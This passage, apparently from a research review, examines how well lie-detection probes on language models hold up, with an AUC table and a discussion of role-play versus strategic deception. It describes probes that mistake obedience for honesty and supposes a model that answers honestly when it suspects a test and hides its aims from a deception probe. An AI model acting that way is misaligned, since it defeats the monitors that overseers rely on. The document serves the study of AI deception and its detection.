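von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes on 8,916 answers from three models. Half of the answers came from the normal assistant, and half came from the same models playing one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. To exclude plain mistakes, the researchers dropped questions that the assistant got wrong. *Propositional Interpretability* would call the character's claim a matter of content and ask for the attitude separately, but they simply count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant would normally say, because users see the same falsehood whatever the reason for it.

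In the first version of the test, every false answer follows a description of a character, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the description. The second version therefore places the true and false answers after the same description. In a third test, the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one follows it. For example, the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows the AUC for six probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

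| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
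| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first five probes all score well when the prompts differ, but two fall below chance when the prompt is the same. All five fall below chance on the formatting test, apparently because they score obedience as honesty. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the sixth probe to avoid this problem, so its perfect score on the formatting test was expected. Its 0.976 with the same prompt is more impressive because it had not been trained on any of the characters. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones but only 0.171 with the same prompt, so these tests don't cover everything that can distort a probe's scores.

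The sixth probe's success suggests that a model playing a flat-earther still has information about the shape of the Earth. It doesn't show that the model is deceiving anyone, since whoever wrote the prompt asked for a flat-earther. The researchers also trained this probe on statements they had inserted into the model's replies. A signal that appears even when the model didn't choose the words is more like a judgement that a statement is false than an intention to mislead.

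The same question arises for *Rift* (2026), because the model was asked to lie, even though it invented the details itself. *Rift* reports that a measure of activations called residual rank perfectly separated these lies from truthful answers. The measure rose further when the model was told to hide the lie, but *Rift* cautions that this prompt was also longer and that length alone can raise the measure.

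A probe meant to detect deception may also detect text about deception instead. Researchers sometimes label an answer deceptive if the model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues point out that a probe could then learn to detect such statements and miss a model that deceives without writing its plan down. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that earlier benchmarks often made the opposite error, counting a model as deceptive when it simply didn't know the answer.

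### Whether belief-like and intention-like talk is enough

Safety researchers may not need to settle whether a model really has beliefs or intentions. Chalmers suggests speaking of "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. For example, we can predict when a thermostat will turn on the heating by saying that it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards also allow a state to be more or less belief-like. A patient who takes a dangerous dose is harmed whether the model that recommended it was malicious or playing a role. In either case, a developer can use the toxic persona feature as a warning.

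This argument works well when the developer can observe the behaviour. If a feature's activity predicts dangerous medical advice, researchers can test the prediction on new questions without using the word "intention". The toxic persona was also easy to correct. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%.

A model with a real intention to deceive might behave in ways that nobody has observed yet. It might answer honestly whenever it suspected a test and look for another method if one stopped working, whereas a model playing a villain has no reason to do either. Smith and colleagues argue that a detector validated on role-play and instructed lies might not work on strategic deception, and that researchers don't yet have enough clear examples of strategic deception to check. They accept that the detector might still generalise.

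Developers can therefore describe what a monitor detects in terms of intention if they have tested it on the behaviour they want to catch, but using such descriptions as a reason to trust a model is risky. A model that had learned to hide its aims might still score low on a "deception" probe trained on role-play, and this is the case in which developers would most need the probe to work.
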